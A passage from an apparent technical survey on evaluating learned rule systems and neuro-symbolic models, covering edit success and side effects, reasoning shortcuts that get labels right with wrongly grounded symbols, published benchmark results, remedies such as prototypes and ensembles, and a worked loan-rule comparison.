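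To test how well a system accepts corrections, evaluators can list the answers that an edit should change, make the edit and calculate:

- success = intended changes that happened / all intended changes
- side effects = other answers that changed / all answers that should have stayed the same

Low edit success means another rule still produces the old answer. Many side effects mean the edited rule affects more cases than its author realised.

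Learning a rule system takes labelled examples, computing time and the designer's work on predicates. Adding a rule later also takes time, measured from noticing a mistake to having a corrected and retested system. Evaluators should record this time as the system grows, because an increase suggests that each new rule interferes with more of the old ones. The logs of ripple-down rules are a rare example of such a record.

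### The meaning of learned symbols

A system can score well on all these criteria even when its conditions have the wrong meaning. This is a particular risk when a network learns to supply the conditions from images or documents and the training data contain only the final answers. For example, if the correct label is "A or B but not both", a network that inverts both symbols still produces the correct label.

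| True A | True B | Correct label | Network's A | Network's B | System's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every label is right and every symbol is wrong. The table covers all possible cases, so collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Evaluators need people to annotate the symbols in some test inputs, so that they can calculate:

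- symbol accuracy = symbol values that match the annotations / all symbol values checked

In this example it is 0%, even though label accuracy is 100%. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls such a solution a reasoning shortcut, meaning one that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true symbols.

The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops the car at the right times, but for the wrong reason. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

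The number of possible shortcuts grows very quickly with the number of symbol combinations that share a label. If M combinations share a label, the network can map each one to any of the M without changing the label, which gives M^M possible mappings. For "A or B but not both", two combinations lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings get every label right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The loan rules have five positive and three negative cases, so 5⁵ × 3³ = 84,375 mappings get every label right, and only one of them is correct.

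These counts assume a network that receives the whole input at once and can learn any reading. If a separate network reads each symbol from its own part of the input, only the correct reading of the loan rules remains. "A or B but not both" still has one shortcut, the double inversion.

### Measuring symbol accuracy

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of adjustable tasks that are prone to shortcuts. It includes measures of symbol quality and a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task has before anyone trains a system on it. The tool translates the question into a logical formula and approximately counts its solutions. According to Marconato and colleagues, the tool assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, because the formula would otherwise be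 far too large.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a procedure for checking whether a task has any shortcuts. It also proves that this problem is coNP-complete, that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Exact checks may therefore be impractical for large tasks.

When a system learns its rules as well as its symbols, the number of possible errors rises further. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. For digits from 0 to 4, they report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns it. A direct count with one network reading both digits gives 179 shortcuts for the fixed rule instead of 64, but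 the increase is still very large.

They then trained several systems on the full range of digits. One task was to predict the sum, which has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately. The other was to predict only whether the sum was odd. The learned symbols had no names, so the researchers used the best-fitting match between them and the true digits. They scored the rules by applying them to the true digits and checking the resulting labels. The table shows average F1 scores.

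| System | Sum: labels | Sum: symbols | Sum: rules | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: symbols | Odd or even: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, given the correct rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

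On the odd-or-even task, the systems usually gave the right label, but they identified the symbols poorly, and their learned rules did about as well as guessing when given the true digits. Even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, often misread the digits. On images of simple objects, label scores were 0.99, while symbol scores were at most 0.25.

The researchers also measured collapse, which is 1 − p/m if the network uses only p of the m available symbols. Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse of 0.80, which is the value it would have if it used two of the ten digit symbols, one for odd digits and one for even. Such a system would have a symbol score of about 0.07 if all digits were equally common. This matches the table, so Deep Symbolic Learning had apparently learned to separate odd digits from even ones, the simplest distinction that produced the right labels.

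A system that predicts labels accurately on familiar data can also fail when the data change. In another test, the training pairs of digits were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, and the test pairs were even-odd. A system can fit the training pairs by recording each digit as 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second number from the first. For even-odd pairs, this gives −1, which is neither label. The concept bottleneck network scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the new ones. Adding annotations for every symbol raised its score on the new pairs to 0.40, and supervising the rules as well raised it to 0.97.

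### Remedies for shortcuts

Developers can try to remove shortcuts by changing the data, the rules, the network or the training objective. Marconato and colleagues show how more varied data can help. Suppose a system learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

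They also suggest training the system to predict the product of the digits as well as the sum, and claim that the original two examples then allow only the correct reading. This is wrong, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products. A second task helps only if the shortcut gives wrong answers on it.

In the driving example, developers could add a rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A network that reported a red light whenever it detected a pedestrian would break this rule at green lights. But for some tasks, such as addition, the rules are already complete, so developers have no further rule to add.

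Annotating the symbols is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to annotate every combination. Prototypes need far fewer annotations. The network represents each input as a list of numbers, averages the lists for a few annotated examples of each symbol to get that symbol's prototype, and assigns a new input to the symbol with the nearest prototype. Marconato and colleagues report that this can remove as many shortcuts as full annotation if the symbols form well-separated clusters. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests the approach on tasks including a set of digit sums with 49 possible shortcuts. Earlier methods of this kind need a new training objective for each set of rules, while *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses the same objective for every task.

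Other remedies don't need annotations. Training a network to reconstruct its input from its symbols discourages it from using one symbol for both 3 and 5, but not from swapping their symbols. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) link each network output to exactly one logical statement. They report significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks than with earlier methods that used soft probabilities.

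Success on digits doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues summarized published tests of four remedies on the driving task, including annotation and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut. Results are also worse when the system learns its own rules. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues tested reconstruction and two other methods that need no annotations on an odd-or-even task. The methods didn't improve the symbols or the rules, even in combination, though one of them, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same symbols, did reduce collapse.

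If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least show which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks and encourages them to interpret the symbols differently while still fitting the labels. If the networks disagree about "pedestrian" but agree about "green light", users know to distrust "pedestrian" and collect annotations for it next. Agreement doesn't prove that a symbol is correct, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

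A single network often can't represent this kind of doubt. Suppose the true symbols are "A yes, B no" and the only alternative inverts both, giving "A no, B yes". The network should give each reading a probability of 50%. But if it treats the symbols as independent, with a 50% chance of "yes" for each, it also gives "both yes" a 25% chance, which leads to the wrong label.

Renaming can repair some errors. If a network has consistently inverted "A", calling the symbol "not A" and adjusting the rules makes the symbol and the rules correct. But renaming can't separate several digits that the network has merged into one symbol. Evaluators may therefore match unnamed symbols to the annotations before scoring them, but they shouldn't rename symbols that already have names, because readers will rely on those names.

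### Two rule sets from one incomplete sample

The loan example shows how the criteria can conflict. Suppose the sample lacks cases 3 and 5, the applicants with no guarantor and only one of the other two advantages. Two learners both start with the rule "if guarantor, repaid", which does not cover case 7. The cautious learner includes both of that applicant's advantages and adds "if steady income and low debt, repaid". The brief learner uses as few conditions as possible and adds "if steady income, repaid". Both rule sets correctly classify all six cases in the sample.

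| Criterion | Cautious learner | Brief learner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the six sampled cases | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all eight cases | 100% | 87.5% |
| Equivalent to the true rule | yes | no: wrong on case 5 |
| Stability of rules after adding case 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Stability of predictions after adding case 5 | 100% | 75% |
| Coverage without a default answer | 75% | 100% |
| Number of conditions | 3 | 2 |
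| Success of an edit about guarantors | 3 of 3 changes | 2 of 3 changes |

The two rule sets are equally accurate on the sample, and both would pass a comparison of printout and program, so neither test can separate them. Choosing the smaller set would pick the wrong one. If a borrower like case 5 joins the sample and doesn't repay, the brief learner replaces "steady income" with "low debt", which corrects case 5 but introduces a mistake on case 3. The cautious learner's rules stay the same.

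To measure coverage, each learner has to write a rule for "not repaid" instead of using it as the default. The only borrower in the sample who did not repay is case 1, who has no guarantor, no steady income and high debt. The cautious learner's rule requires all three conditions, so its system abstains on cases 3 and 5, the only cases missing from the sample. The brief learner can write "if no guarantor and no steady income, not repaid", which gives complete coverage but a confident wrong answer on case 5. It could equally have written "if no guarantor and high debt, not repaid". Case 5 would then trigger rules with opposite answers, and the conflict would reveal the problem.

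The last row assumes courts stop enforcing guarantees, so borrowers repay only if they have both a steady income and low debt. The lender deletes the guarantor rule, which should reverse the answers for cases 2, 4 and 6. With the brief learner's rules, the lender still accepts case 6 because the applicant has a steady income. This mistake didn't affect the answer before because the guarantor rule also accepted case 6.

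None of these results would show whether two symbols had been swapped. If a network read income and debt from scanned documents and confused the two, the cautious learner's rules would still give the right answer in all eight cases because they treat the two symbols alike, but symbol accuracy for income and debt would be only 50%.

### Conflicting criteria and missing benchmarks

Improving one result can worsen another. Shorter rules are easier to follow but may leave out a condition that matters. Abstaining more often can raise accuracy on the cases the system answers, but it lowers coverage. Bertsimas and Digalakis had to give up some predictive power to make their trees more stable. Small corrections take little work and have few side effects, but they can leave a longer rule set than relearning all the rules would. A single combined score would hide these trade-offs, so evaluators should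 report each result separately and decide in advance which ones matter most for the intended use. For example, a lending system that can refer difficult applications to staff can tolerate more abstention than a system that has to act at once.

There are many public datasets for testing accuracy, standard tasks with known answers for relational learning, and rsbench for symbol accuracy. There are formulas for stability but no agreed procedure for measuring it. The score depends on how much of the data changes and whether nearby cut-off points count as the same. Studies with human readers use different tasks and groups of people, so their results are hard to compare.

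There seems to be no accepted benchmark for abstention, the side effects of edits or the effort of adding a rule. A test of edits could be fairly simple. It would need a public set of trained systems and a list of corrections, each with the answers it should change, and it would count the answers that actually change. Measuring the effort of adding rules would be harder, because researchers would have to follow people maintaining a system for months or years.
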